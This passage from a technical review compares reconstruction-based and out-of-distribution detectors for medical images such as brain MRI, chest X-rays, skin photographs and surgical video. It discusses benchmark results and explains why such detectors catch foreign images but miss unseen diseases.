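A model can also score well on slices when its map marks the wrong place. When Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee flipped one model's maps or swapped their axes, its Dice score for overlap with the true outline fell by 0.34 to 0.50, but its slice-level AUROC, based on the highest map value in each slice, changed by at most 0.012.

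### Why better reconstruction can mean worse detection

A short code can hold the general shape of a brain but not its fine detail, so healthy folds are blurred in the reconstruction and leave residuals. A longer code preserves the folds but can also preserve the lesion.

Baur and colleagues measured this trade-off in networks of the same basic design, trained on scans of 110 healthy people from one machine. One autoencoder compressed each 128 × 128-pixel slice to 128 numbers. Another used a grid of 8,192 numbers that preserved spatial position. The second network's average error was 27% lower on healthy tissue, but it was also 56% lower on MS lesions, because the network copied them. Its best possible Dice score was 0.23, compared with 0.39 for the first. Both scores use the threshold that worked best on the test scans, which a hospital could not know in advance. A developer who chose the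 network with the lower reconstruction error would therefore have chosen the worse detector.

The variational autoencoder (VAE), introduced earlier as a density model, also restricts which codes the network can use. Its encoder gives a mean and a spread for each number in the code, and its decoder works from a random draw. Training minimises:

total error = reconstruction error + λ × distance of the codes from a standard bell curve

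λ sets the weight of the second term, which discourages unusual codes that could describe a lesion. On the same MS scans, the VAE's error was 56% higher than the plain autoencoder's on healthy tissue but 79% higher on lesions, and the best possible Dice rose to 0.47. A slower variant starts from the patient's scan and alters it over 500 steps until the VAE rates it as typical of healthy brains. It reached just under 0.50.

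Generative adversarial networks produce sharper reconstructions, but Baur and colleagues found that the anatomy often differed from the patient's. A misplaced fold leaves one residual where the network placed it and another where it should have been. Newer networks still have the opposite problem of reproducing abnormal regions, and *Image-conditioned latent rectified flow models for 3D medical anomaly localisation* describes this tendency in powerful decoders as a key limitation of reconstruction-based detection.

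### How noise sets the balance

Developers train a denoising autoencoder to recover healthy scans from copies with added noise. The network doesn't have to compress each scan into a short code, so it can include direct connections that carry fine detail from input to output and keep healthy folds sharp. Developers hope it will remove lesions as it removes noise.

The type of noise matters. *Denoising Autoencoders for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain MRI* (2022) generated noise at low resolution and then enlarged it, so it formed blobs instead of specks. With this change, a simple network found tumours better than VAEs and other more complex methods of the time.

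Fine noise can't hide a large lesion because the noise averages out. Suppose the noise in each pixel has a standard deviation of 0.3, and a lesion is 0.2 brighter than the tissue around it. Averaged over a lesion of 4 pixels, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.15, almost as large as the difference in brightness. Over a tumour of 10,000 pixels, it is only 0.003, so the tumour remains obvious. Blobs of noise as large as the tumour do not average out.

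Diffusion models learn to remove noise of every strength, usually over many small steps. To check a scan, the detector first mixes it with noise and then lets the model clean up the result:

noisy scan = √a × scan + √(1 − a) × noise

The value of a falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. At a = 0.9, the mixture contains the scan at 95% of its strength and the noise at 32%. The lesion is still visible, so the model is likely to restore it. At a = 0.1, the scan is at 32% and the noise at 95%. The lesion is mostly gone, but so are the patient's own folds, and the model replaces them with plausible ones that leave residuals in healthy tissue. No single setting suits every lesion, because a large tumour can remain visible at a noise level that erases the fine anatomy.

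Researchers have proposed several methods to ease this trade-off. Some give the model a summary of the original scan, so that the reconstruction keeps the scan's overall brightness. *Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging* (Mahé, Bannier and colleagues, 2025), a review of 33 studies, describes others that add noise to one patch at a time, or put untouched parts of the original scan back after a first pass.

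Two of the strongest recent methods, Disyre and REFLECT, also train a network to remove artificial lesions that developers insert into healthy scans. This trains the network more directly on what to erase, but it may then miss lesions unlike the artificial ones. Testing on artificial anomalies can also overstate a detector's performance. Mahé and colleagues raise this concern about data from the MOOD challenge, a contest for such detectors.

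### A brightness threshold as a rival

*Challenging Current Semi-Supervised Anomaly Segmentation Methods for Brain MRI* (Meissen, Kaissis and Rueckert, 2021) showed that a method with no training matched or beat most of these networks. The method used FLAIR scans, a type of MRI in which fluid looks dark and many lesions look bright. It adjusted each scan's contrast to even out differences between scanners, marked every voxel above a brightness threshold, and deleted regions smaller than 20 voxels.

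The table gives best possible Dice scores. The results for trained models come from earlier papers. White matter hyperintensities are small bright spots common in older people.

| FLAIR scans | Brightness threshold | Best trained model compared |
|---|---|---|
| MS, 30 patients | 0.374 | 0.333 |
| MS, 5 patients scanned repeatedly | 0.431 | 0.342 |
| Tumours, four slices per scan | 0.738 | 0.759 |
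| White matter hyperintensities, four slices per scan | 0.557 | 0.441 |

Meissen and colleagues suspect that the networks found lesions mainly because the lesions were bright in the original scan, and that subtracting the reconstruction made the map worse. Their threshold can only find bright lesions, so it would miss, for example, the brain shrinkage in Alzheimer's disease. They argue that pixel residuals can't reliably detect this shrinkage either.

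In the *MedIAnomaly* (2024) benchmark, a brightness threshold also outperformed methods newer than the early autoencoders. It came second at outlining tumours on FLAIR scans, ahead of advanced diffusion methods. The best recent networks may have overtaken it. Mahé and colleagues list a Dice score of 0.85 for REFLECT on FLAIR tumour scans, while the threshold scored 0.67 when Meissen and colleagues used most of the brain instead of four slices. However, the two scores come from different versions of the data, and REFLECT had trained on tumour-free slices from the same collection as the test scans. Papers that test a new method on FLAIR should therefore report the threshold's score on the same scans.

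### Results by lesion, size and sequence

The broadest recent comparison is by Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025), in *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*. They trained eight methods on scans of almost 3,000 healthy people and chose each threshold on about 92 separate scans, so the scores are closer to what a hospital could expect. The table shows Dice scores for three methods:

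- Disyre learns to remove artificial lesions with random shapes, textures and brightness.
- ANDi, which Frotscher also developed, is a diffusion model that compares its predictions with the scan at several noise levels.
- FAE reconstructs a scan's features instead of its pixels, using a network trained on everyday photographs.

T1 and T2 are two standard types of MRI scan that show tissues with different contrast.

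| Lesions and type of scan | Disyre | ANDi | FAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours, T2 | 0.645 | 0.425 | 0.467 |
| Tumours, T1 | 0.264 | 0.232 | 0.437 |
| Stroke, T1, scanners used in training | 0.432 | 0.281 | 0.183 |
| Stroke, T1, other scanners | 0.384 | 0.209 | 0.166 |
| Stroke, T1, scanner unknown, mostly small lesions | 0.191 | 0.118 | 0.047 |
| MS, T2 | 0.172 | 0.104 | 0.031 |
| White matter hyperintensities, T1 | 0.109 | 0.052 | 0.016 |

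The type of scan can matter as much as the method. Disyre scored more than twice as high on T2 scans, where the tumours are bright, as on T1 scans of the same tumours. Mahé and colleagues report a similar but smaller difference for REFLECT, with best possible scores of 0.70 on T1, 0.80 on T2 and 0.85 on FLAIR.

Lesion size has an even clearer effect. *OpenMAP-HIE* (2026) tested a diffusion model on newborns with brain injury from a lack of oxygen. The model's Dice score was 0.60 when lesions filled at least 5% of the brain, 0.29 when they filled 1% to 5%, and 0.08 when they filled less than 1%. Smoothing the anomaly map raised the last score only to 0.14. Before smoothing, the model also had a lower average precision than a plain denoising autoencoder, an older and simpler method (0.37 against 0.67).

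Part of the effect of lesion size comes from how the Dice score is calculated. Suppose a detector finds every voxel of a lesion and wrongly marks 400 others. Dice is 0.98 if the lesion has 10,000 voxels, but 0.33 if it has 100. A low score for MS can therefore mean that the detector found the lesions but also marked too much other tissue. This is still a problem for a doctor, because most of the marked area would be healthy.

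Adding more scans of healthy brains to the training set would probably not improve lesion detection much. When Frotscher and colleagues cut the training set to 92 scans, about 3% of its full size, most methods found lesions almost as well as before.

Published scores are often higher than those in independent tests. *A Principled Approach to Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* gives the original Dice scores for the second version of Disyre as 0.73 for tumours on T2 and 0.51 on T1. Frotscher and colleagues tested the same version and obtained 0.645 and 0.264. REFLECT's original score on T2 was 0.80, but Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee obtained 0.55. They trained it on scans of healthy volunteers from London hospitals instead of tumour-free slices from patients, and set the threshold on separate scans. Healthy volunteers are the fairer choice, since a tumour can also distort parts of the brain it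 has not reached.

Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee also found that technical mistakes can produce plausible but wrong results. Mixing up the order of the image axes and ignoring a crop together lowered a diffusion model's voxel-level AUROC from 0.87 to 0.58. Even without mistakes, the ranking of methods by Dice was unstable. The researchers calculated Dice in 2,592 defensible ways, varying choices such as the threshold rule and the averaging method. REFLECT and two diffusion models each ranked first in 26% to 39% of these calculations.

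Supervised networks, which are trained on outlines of lesions, are more accurate than reconstruction methods, as Behrendt, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024) state in *Combining Reconstruction-based Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Supervised Segmentation for Brain MRIs*. Meissen and colleagues concede that their threshold is also less accurate than supervised networks. A hospital that wants to find tumours or MS lesions should therefore use a supervised network, since large sets of outlines exist for both. Reconstruction is more useful for diseases whose lesions no one has outlined, although small, faint lesions from a rare disease would be hard to detect this way too.

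### Whether reconstruction can check inputs

A hospital could run a reconstruction detector before its diagnostic software, as Kadhim and colleagues propose for radiotherapy. Their detector did better on faulty pelvic scans than on brain scans with lesions.

As with the endoscopy detector trained on normal images, the main difficulty is that a detector trained on healthy brains would flag patients with tumours, even if the diagnostic model is meant to outline tumours. The developers could train the detector on tumour scans instead, but it would then learn to reconstruct tumours and perhaps other lesions. It might still flag a metal implant or a missing part of the head, but it would be less likely to flag an unfamiliar disease.

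A new scanner raises the residuals. In Baur and colleagues' tables, the VAE's error on healthy tissue doubled on MS scans from one other source and rose 3.5-fold on scans from a second, although they concluded that it hardly changed. Frotscher and colleagues ran their detectors on scans of healthy people and counted the voxels wrongly marked as abnormal. The table gives their results for T1 scans. Few of the training scans came from scanners with a field strength of 1.5 tesla.

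| Method | Familiar type of scan | Other 3-tesla scanners | Other 1.5-tesla scanners |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIAD | 8.3% | 10.6% | 12.3% |
| IterMask | 1.7% | 14.2% | 16.0% |
| FAE | 0.22% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| ANDi | 0.38% | 0.58% | 0.48% |
| Disyre | 0.04% | 0.20% | 0.08% |

RIAD and IterMask hide parts of the scan and predict them from the rest. IterMask marked eight to nine times as many voxels on the unfamiliar scanners, and an input check could use this increase. The scanner may not explain all of it, because the groups may also have differed in age and other ways. Disyre, the best overall at finding lesions, marked very few voxels on any scanner. A good lesion detector may be a poor scanner check because its developers want it to ignore differences between scanners.

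Normal ageing also raises the score. In 725 healthy adults from a study of ageing, all eight methods marked more voxels in older people, although the training scans covered ages 6 to 89. They also marked more in men than in women. On T1 scans, FAE marked 1.05% of voxels in men and 0.60% in women. An input check with one threshold for everyone would therefore reject more scans from older people and men, even when the scans were good and the brains healthy. Frotscher and colleagues suggest thresholds that depend on age, sex or scanner.

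The brain studies did not test motion separately, and its effect probably depends on the method. Ghosts add edges that a healthy brain doesn't have, so they should leave residuals. Blur may instead make the residual lower than that of a sharp scan, because an autoencoder with a short code loses fine detail and a blurred scan has little to lose. A detector that flags only high residuals would then pass the blurred scan. Kadhim and colleagues report good results on simulated faults, but these don't show whether residuals alone can detect motion, because their detector also uses other information.

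Most of these methods remove the skull from the image and align the brain with a standard template before running the network. Either step can fail, so some unsuitable scans may never reach the network in usable form. Frotscher and colleagues had to switch to another program for some scans with large lesions, and excluded one scan because skull removal had failed. A hospital would have to check these steps separately, since poor skull removal could produce large residuals even if the original scan was good.

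## How detectors compare on medical benchmarks

In most of the studies described so far, researchers tested their own method on data they had chosen. A benchmark runs many methods on the same images under the same rules, which makes the methods easier to compare. The results still depend on which unfamiliar images the benchmark contains and on whether the detectors were given examples of them beforehand.

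### How a benchmark works

Benchmark designers split one in-distribution dataset into three parts. They train the diagnostic model on the first part and keep the others for tuning and testing the detectors. They add several kinds of OOD images to the tuning and test sets, such as images of other body parts or diseases and images from other scanners. Developers use the tuning set to choose a detector's settings, such as its threshold or the k in a nearest-neighbour score. The published results come from the test set.

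Including OOD images in the tuning set can inflate a detector's benchmark results. Suppose a detector combines a measure of brightness with a measure of shape, and all the OOD images used for tuning come from one hospital with unusually dark scans. Tuning will put nearly all the weight on brightness. The detector will then do very well on other scans from that hospital, but it could miss a scan of normal brightness that shows an unfamiliar disease. Clinics face unfamiliar cases like this because nobody can collect examples of every kind of unsuitable image in advance.

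Cao and colleagues called tuning and testing on images from the same OOD dataset "overly optimistic". In their 2020 benchmark, they tuned detectors on some OOD sources and tested them on others. For example, the foreign images for their frontal chest X-ray model came from 14 sources. Nine were collections of material such as everyday photographs, symbols and random noise, and the other five were sets of X-rays, each of a different body part. They picked three sources at random for tuning and tested on the other 11.

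### Early results on unseen chest diseases

Cao and colleagues tested the detectors of the time on frontal and side-view chest X-rays, retinal photographs and lymph node tissue. On the X-rays and retinal photographs, many methods were adequate at detecting foreign images and badly acquired ones. No method was significantly better than guessing, across the repeated trials, at detecting the four chest conditions held back from training.

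The best method on average was one of the simplest, an ordinary classifier that uses the diagnostic network's features and learns to separate familiar images from the OOD images in the tuning set. Cao and colleagues suspect that it did well because they tuned it on several OOD sources rather than one. When they added more sources to the tuning set in a further experiment, the gap between the four best methods narrowed quickly. The ranking therefore depended partly on how many kinds of OOD image the tuning set contained.

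### The MOOD challenge

The Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis Challenge (MOOD), first held in 2020, prevents tuning on the test data by keeping the test scans secret. In the first challenge, described in *MOOD 2020* (Zimmerer, Full and colleagues, 2022), teams received 800 brain MRI scans and 550 abdominal CT scans, all without apparent anomalies, and had to use the same method for both. They submitted a program, which the organisers ran on the hidden scans. The program scored each scan as a whole in one task and every pixel in the other.

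The normal and abnormal test scans came from the same two collections as the training scans. The organisers avoided mixing sources because a detector could have reacted to differences between scanners instead of to the anomalies. They created most of the anomalies artificially by leaving out slices, blurring or deforming the scan, or inserting a tumour or a picture of a gorilla. They also included some scans with rare natural conditions.

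Eight teams submitted working programs for each task. The organisers ranked them by average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds. The winner on whole scans scored 0.96 for the brain and 0.87 for the abdomen, where five teams finished within 0.02 of one another. The winner at locating the anomaly scored only 0.45 for the brain and 0.39 for the abdomen. These figures cannot be compared with AUROC, because average precision depends on the share of abnormal scans, which the organisers did not disclose.

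The detectors were much better at finding damage to the whole scan than local anomalies or medical conditions. For most kinds of anomaly, a doctor would have had to inspect more than half the scans to find 95% of the cases. Zimmerer and colleagues found it hard to recommend any of the methods for clinical use.

The artificial anomalies may also have favoured some methods. The winning team had trained its network to find patches made by blending two scans. The same team won when the organisers replaced the anomalies with plain spheres and cubes. *Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis Challenge 2024* describes a later edition, which again uses brain MRI and abdominal CT, with over 600 scans in each dataset.

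### Simple histograms against elaborate detectors

In *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (2023), Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues built a benchmark for models that outline structures in 3D scans. One model outlined lung nodules on chest CT, and the other outlined a benign tumour of the hearing and balance nerve on brain MRI. The team tested six existing methods on 13 kinds of shift, then added a far simpler method of their own:

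1. It counts how many voxels fall into each range of brightness, which gives a histogram of the scan.
2. It compresses the histogram with principal component analysis.
3. It measures the distance to the most similar training scan, or the Mahalanobis distance to all of them.

The histogram method ignores where anything is in the scan and does not use the outlining model. The table shows the percentage of OOD scans that would pass at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar scans, so guessing would give 95%. The histogram column is for the nearest-neighbour version. The "network features" method also uses a nearest-neighbour distance, but on a summary of the outlining model's features. The next method learns from artificial anomalies, as the best entries in MOOD did.

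| Shift | Histogram | Network features | Artificial anomalies | Ensemble of five networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT, head instead of chest | 0% | 0% | 12% | 51% |
| CT, abdomen instead of chest | 51% | 13% | 56% | 93% |
| CT, COVID-19 patients | 54% | 75% | 51% | 58% |
| CT, other scanners | 88% | 89% | 73% | 90% |
| MRI, other scanners | 0% | 0% | 15% | 66% |
| MRI, another type of brain tumour | 0% | 0% | 10% | 81% |
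| MRI, simulated motion | 0% | 58% | 73% | 88% |
| Average of all 13 shifts | 25% | 31% | 38% | 75% |

On average, the histogram missed the fewest OOD scans, and it takes almost no computing time. An earlier version came second at scoring whole scans in the 2022 MOOD challenge, according to *Solving Sample-Level Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images* (2022). Vasiliuk and colleagues conclude that many shifts in 3D scans are simple changes in brightness, which the elaborate detectors often overlook.

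The histogram method failed on several CT shifts. It detected every MRI scan from other scanners but only 12% of the CT scans, probably because CT brightness follows a fixed physical scale and MRI brightness does not. No other method detected more than 27% of those CT scans. A detector's average score across shifts therefore depends heavily on which shifts the benchmark includes.

The method trained on artificial anomalies did best on patches of added noise, blur or altered contrast, which resemble those anomalies. Vasiliuk and colleagues point out that no medical imaging process produces such patches, so success on them has no clinical value.

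### OpenMIBOOD

Gutbrod and colleagues published the most extensive of these medical comparisons in 2025. *OpenMIBOOD* combines 14 datasets into three benchmarks and tests 24 post-hoc detectors, which developers can add to a finished model without retraining it. The near-OOD images are:

- for a model that recognises dividing cells in tissue from one type of tumour, cells from six other types, some of them from dogs
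- for a model that names instruments in gallbladder surgery, video of other instruments, bowel operations and robotic surgery on pigs
- for a model that recognises Alzheimer's disease on MRI, scans of people with strokes or brain tumours, and CT scans

The table gives the AUROC of eight detectors on these images. For comparison, the last column shows their results on near-OOD images in ImageNet-1k, a benchmark of everyday photographs. SCALE rescales the features before computing an energy score.

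| Detector | Cells | Surgery | Brain | Medical average | Everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, many layers | 91.8% | 97.1% | 99.5% | 96.1% | 54.5% |
| ViM | 62.7% | 81.1% | 98.4% | 80.7% | 72.1% |
| Residual | 65.8% | 77.0% | 96.7% | 79.8% | 48.4% |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 63.2% | 76.5% | 96.2% | 78.6% | 55.4% |
| Nearest neighbour | 61.6% | 55.4% | 97.7% | 71.6% | 71.1% |
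| SCALE | 55.7% | 39.0% | 84.3% | 59.7% | 81.4% |
| Highest softmax probability | 55.9% | 50.2% | 53.5% | 53.2% | 76.0% |
| Energy | 56.9% | 40.2% | 49.4% | 48.8% | 76.4% |

Detectors that use the network's features did much better on the medical images than those that use only its output. In the surgical frames, for example, the model's average confidence in the label "grasper" was higher on the pig operations (94%) than on familiar frames (79%). The features of the pig frames mostly lay close to those of graspers. The energy score had an AUROC of 14% on these frames, meaning it usually ranked the familiar frame as the more unusual one. The nearest-neighbour score also failed, at 41%, but Residual reached 95%. The robotic instruments probably resembled graspers in the main features but differed in directions along which familiar frames barely vary.

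### How tuning helped the winner

The winning method computes a Mahalanobis distance at many layers and takes a weighted sum. It uses the tuning set to learn the weights that best separate familiar images from OOD ones. Gutbrod and colleagues took the OOD tuning images from the same near-OOD datasets they used for testing. The images were different, but the method could still learn which layers reveal, for example, the scanner behind a particular dataset. Gutbrod and colleagues warn that its results may be misleading. Other detectors used the same tuning images, but only to choose a few settings. For a hospital that has no examples of the unsuitable images it will receive, ViM's 80.7% is a more realistic guide than 96.1%, though even 80.7% may be optimistic.

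Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, examined the weights. The method weighted early layers most heavily for some of the cell images, middle layers for surgical video and late layers for everyday photographs. For the photographs, tuning on a different OOD dataset also changed the weights. A hospital that tunes the method on one kind of unsuitable image may therefore end up with the wrong weights for another kind.

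Krumpl and colleagues' own detector, PRISM, needs no OOD images for tuning. Like Lotfi and colleagues' detector, it joins the features from several layers into one list. It multiplies the Mahalanobis distance along the main directions of variation by the squared length of the part of the features outside those directions. Besides near-OOD and far-OOD images, Krumpl and colleagues use a third group, extreme-OOD, for the largest shifts. Averaged over all three groups in *OpenMIBOOD*, PRISM's AUROC was 94.9%, compared with 98.4% for the tuned Mahalanobis method and 85.4% for the best of the other detectors. PRISM used the same settings for medical images, everyday photographs and industrial inspection images, so its result is less likely to depend on one benchmark, although its developers ran the comparison.

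### Why rankings from everyday photographs did not carry over

SCALE was the best of the 24 detectors on near-OOD photographs but averaged below 60% on medical images. Residual did well on medical images but no better than chance on photographs. Results on photographs are therefore probably a poor basis for choosing a detector for medical images.

Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that distances may be more informative for medical images because the features of familiar images form more compact groups. Medical images vary less, with a standard deviation of pixel brightness of about 0.15 in their cell and surgery datasets, compared with 0.23 in ImageNet-1k. Medical models also tend to have few classes, whereas ImageNet-1k has a thousand. They leave this explanation for others to test.

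Krumpl and colleagues' results cast doubt on this explanation, because in their tests distances also worked well on photographs. On ImageNet-1k, the last-layer Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 89.8% and energy only 41.7%, roughly the reverse of Gutbrod and colleagues' figures. Krumpl and colleagues' average also includes the extreme-OOD group, which can't explain energy's low score. Gutbrod and colleagues' AUROC for energy was 76.4% on near-OOD and 89.6% on far-OOD photographs, so the average would be 55% even with a zero on a third group. The two teams may have trained their networks differently. If so, the contrast between medical images and photographs may depend as much on the network as on the images.

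### What datasets that differ in several ways can prove

In the brain benchmark, the stroke and tumour scans come from different collections than the familiar scans, so they differ in hospital and scanner as well as disease. A high AUROC shows that a detector can separate them from the familiar scans, but not which of these differences it used.

Gutbrod and colleagues left one scanner model, the Siemens Vision, out of training. Its scans are a useful control because they come from the same two groups as the training data, people with Alzheimer's disease and cognitively normal people.

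| Detector | New scanner, same diagnoses | Stroke, other collection | Brain tumour, other collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, many layers | 100% | 98.5% | 100% |
| ViM | 97.6% | 98.2% | 97.0% |
| Nearest neighbour | 97.6% | 96.3% | 96.7% |
| Residual | 93.9% | 95.4% | 94.7% |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 92.6% | 94.7% | 93.8% |

The detectors flagged scans that differed only in coming from a new scanner about as easily as scans of a new disease from another collection. Their high scores for stroke and tumours are therefore little evidence that they responded to the disease.

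The cell benchmark separates the two effects more directly. Two of its seven near-OOD sets come from the same institute as the familiar images, with the same scanner and staining procedure, so the main difference is the type of tumour. The tuned Mahalanobis method's AUROC was 71.5% and 73.8% on these two sets, and about 99% or higher on the other five, where the scanner or staining also changed.

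The difference is even larger at a fixed threshold. Gutbrod and colleagues describe FPR@95 ambiguously, but it must be the share of familiar images that the detector flags when it catches 95% of OOD images, because the values for the cell benchmark are multiples of 1/251 and the test set has 251 familiar images. At that threshold, the detector would have to flag 84% and 87% of familiar images for the two sets from the same institute, but only 1% or 2% for the other five.

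The lower figures matter more for hospitals, because a patient with an unfamiliar disease is usually scanned on the hospital's own scanner. Detectors also did poorly on Cao and colleagues' held-out chest conditions, which likewise came from the same collection as the familiar X-rays. However, the cell test is an imperfect stand-in for an unknown disease. A dividing cell has the same label in every type of tumour, so the model may have classified many of these cells correctly.

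It is hard to remove every other difference between two datasets. For their brain tumour test, Vasiliuk and colleagues selected only scans of the same type and from the same scanner model as the training scans, yet the brightness histogram still detected all of them. The size of the predicted tumour alone detected 99%. Vasiliuk and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets may differ in ways they did not identify, and recommend running such simple methods first to check whether a benchmark's datasets are easy to tell apart.

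Low scores are easier to interpret than high ones, because the detector failed even though it could use any difference between the images. *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (Rai, 2026) tested four scoring methods on two medical image-text models. No combination of method and model had an AUROC above 55% on near-OOD cells, although some exceeded 99% on far-OOD cells. On near-OOD brain scans, AUROC ranged from 25% to 100% across methods and models.

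Some newer benchmarks control more carefully for image source. The near-OOD images in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* come from held-out classes of the same dataset as the familiar images. The chest X-ray test in *CLASP* (2026) uses normal and pneumonia films from one collection as familiar images, and films with other findings from a second, overlapping collection as OOD images. *CLASP* removes the duplicates so that no film counts as both familiar and OOD.

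The brain test in *CLASP* compares healthy people from one collection with tumour patients from another. Adding healthy people from a third collection would show how much of a detector's score comes from the difference between collections.

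## Why foreign images are caught and unseen diseases are missed

A wrist X-ray sent to a chest X-ray model differs from the training images in shape, brightness and texture, and a detector needs to detect only one of these differences. A chest X-ray that shows an unfamiliar disease usually comes from the hospital's own machine and shows the same ribs, heart and lungs as other chest X-rays. This is why Gutbrod and colleagues' best detector easily detected cells that came from another species, scanner and laboratory, but did much worse when little changed except the type of tumour.

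Some foreign images are missed. For the model that names instruments in gallbladder surgery, using the highest softmax probability to detect images of bowel polyps and cataract surgery gave an average AUROC of 33%, which is worse than guessing. Gutbrod and colleagues found that the model was more confident when it labelled polyp images "no instrument" than it was on familiar frames. The label was usually correct, since only ten of the 1,000 polyp images showed an instrument. Unseen diseases are missed more generally, for several reasons that often act together.

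### A disease may change very little of the image

A lung nodule 1 cm across covers about 0.05% of a standard 35 × 43 cm chest film. Many networks shrink their input to 224 × 224 pixels, which would leave the nodule five or six pixels wide. The rest of the film resembles the training images, so averaging a score over the whole image dilutes the nodule's effect. The same happens with small brain lesions.

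Tests with artifacts support this explanation. Some photographs in a public collection of skin lesion images include a colour chart beside the lesion. Anthony and colleagues found that charts covering more than a tenth of the image were easy to detect whatever their colour, but that colour affected how easily smaller charts were detected.

### Classifiers keep the features that separate their own labels

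A detector can also miss a change that is irrelevant to the model's task. The best detector in the surgical benchmark had an average AUROC of only 65% on frames with smoke. Gutbrod and colleagues point out that the smoke often drifts through parts of the frame without instruments, which a model trained to name instruments can ignore. They expect smoke would affect the features more if the task were to name organs, but did not test this.

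*Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021) provides better evidence, from rare skin diseases. The study used 14,427 cases that medical assistants had photographed with ordinary cameras at 17 sites. It treated the 26 most common conditions as known classes and the other 199, each with fewer than 100 cases, as OOD. Rare and common cases came from the same collection, so a detector could not succeed just by recognising a different source.

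Roy and colleagues divided the rare conditions into separate groups for training, tuning and testing, so the 65 test conditions appeared in neither of the other groups. The table compares ways of using the 68 rare conditions in the training group.

| Use of rare conditions in training | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| None, Mahalanobis distance | 68.1% | 90.4% |
| None, highest softmax probability | 72.1% | 81.3% |
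| Outlier exposure (low confidence on all of them) | 72.9% | 81.0% |
| One shared reject class | 75.6% | 72.3% |
| A separate class for each condition | 78.3% | 72.9% |
| Separate classes, plus a penalty for confusing rare with common | 79.4% | 65.9% |

The last four methods all trained on the same 1,111 rare cases, so extra photographs can't explain the gain from giving rare diseases separate classes instead of a shared one. With separate classes, the network had to learn what distinguishes one rare disease from another, and some of those features seem to have helped it detect diseases it had never seen. But the gain was modest, and FPR@95 did not improve until Roy and colleagues added the penalty.

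The model adds up its probabilities for the 26 common conditions and for the 68 rare ones, and the penalty applies during training when the larger total is for the wrong group. At test time, the total for the rare conditions is the OOD score. Raising the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 1 reduced accuracy on common cases from 74% to 50.5% and lowered the AUROC to 71.3%.

Even the best of these results is poor for clinical use. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of similar width, the detector would catch only about a third of the rare cases at a false-alarm rate of 5%, whichever version of FPR@95 the study used.

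Chest X-rays offer a smaller piece of evidence. In *CheXseen*, Shi, Malhi and colleagues (2021) trained a model on films that showed no disease or only diseases from a set of three, leaving out every film with any of six others. They then trained a simple second classifier on 200 labelled studies to recognise the six unseen diseases from the first model's outputs. The AUROC was 0.870 with features from the last hidden layer and 0.851 with the final predictions. The features therefore held useful information about the unseen diseases, and the last step lost a little of it. But the second classifier learned which features to use from labelled examples, which a detector of unknown diseases doesn't have.

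### Ordinary variation can hide the change

Patients differ in age, build and anatomy, and scanners differ in contrast and noise. A distance score doesn't distinguish medically important differences from others, so a healthy patient with an unusual build may get a higher score than an average patient with a disease absent from the training data.

Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to features that vary widely among ordinary images, so a large change in one of these features can produce only a small distance. For example, if colour varies widely among ordinary skin photographs, a mark of an unusual colour may add little to the distance.

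### The Invisible Gorilla effect

This weakness probably explains a surprising finding that Anthony and colleagues published in February 2026, that detectors are better at catching an artifact if it resembles the region the model uses for its diagnosis. They named the effect after a psychology experiment in which people counting basketball passes failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit. People notice unexpected objects more easily when the objects look like what they are watching.

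The study tested 40 detectors in 3,795 configurations, on seven benchmarks with three types of network. The team labelled artifacts by colour in 11,355 images, nearly all skin photographs with ink marks or colour charts. The main classifiers were trained on photographs without such artifacts to tell malignant from benign lesions. An artifact counted as similar if its average colour was close to the reddish brown of the lesions.

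When the artifacts had a dissimilar colour, mean AUROC on the skin photographs fell by 7.1 points for the 17 detectors that use features from inside the network, but by only 1.5 points for the 13 that use its output or last hidden layer. Only one of the 40 detectors, a diffusion model that measures reconstruction error, showed no drop in any of the three skin tests. The table gives the AUROC of three common detectors.

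| Artifact | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour | Highest softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red ink | 77.0% | 85.7% | 69.8% |
| Green, purple or black ink | 63.6% | 70.1% | 68.7% |
| Red, orange or yellow charts | 96.7% | 91.3% | 57.5% |
| The same charts recoloured black | 93.8% | 85.9% | 55.3% |
| Green, blue, black or grey charts | 95.4% | 90.6% | 55.4% |
| The same charts recoloured like a lesion | 96.1% | 89.0% | 61.7% |

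Softmax had the smaller drop, but it is not necessarily the better detector. It did better than Mahalanobis distance on dissimilar ink but was close to guessing on most of the charts. Each figure also comes from the configuration that worked best on that artifact, and a clinic could not know the best configuration in advance. At some layers of the network, red ink was no easier to detect than purple or black.

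Results at a fixed threshold show the same pattern. Anthony and colleagues report a false positive rate at 80% true positives. This must be the share of ink images that pass when 80% of familiar images pass, because most of their red-ink values are possible only as averages over the 22 red-ink images and 25 networks. On that reading, when 20% of familiar images were falsely flagged, Mahalanobis distance caught 46% of images with red ink and 36% of those with other ink. The nearest-neighbour score caught 76% and 43%. Few clinics would accept a detector that flags one good image in five, and these detectors would catch fewer ink images at a threshold that flagged fewer good ones.

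The ink results are uncertain because they rest on few red-ink images. An AUROC based on 22 unusual images could easily be off by 10 points in either direction, and testing 25 networks on the same images doesn't reduce that error. For the feature-based detectors, the average drop was about 12 points on ink but only 2 on charts, where the groups were much larger.

Two controls make the effect more convincing. The photographs with red charts might have differed from the others in some other way, so the team changed the charts' colours but not their texture. Recolouring reddish charts black lowered the AUROC of all three detectors in the table, and recolouring dissimilar charts to match the lesions raised it for two of the three.

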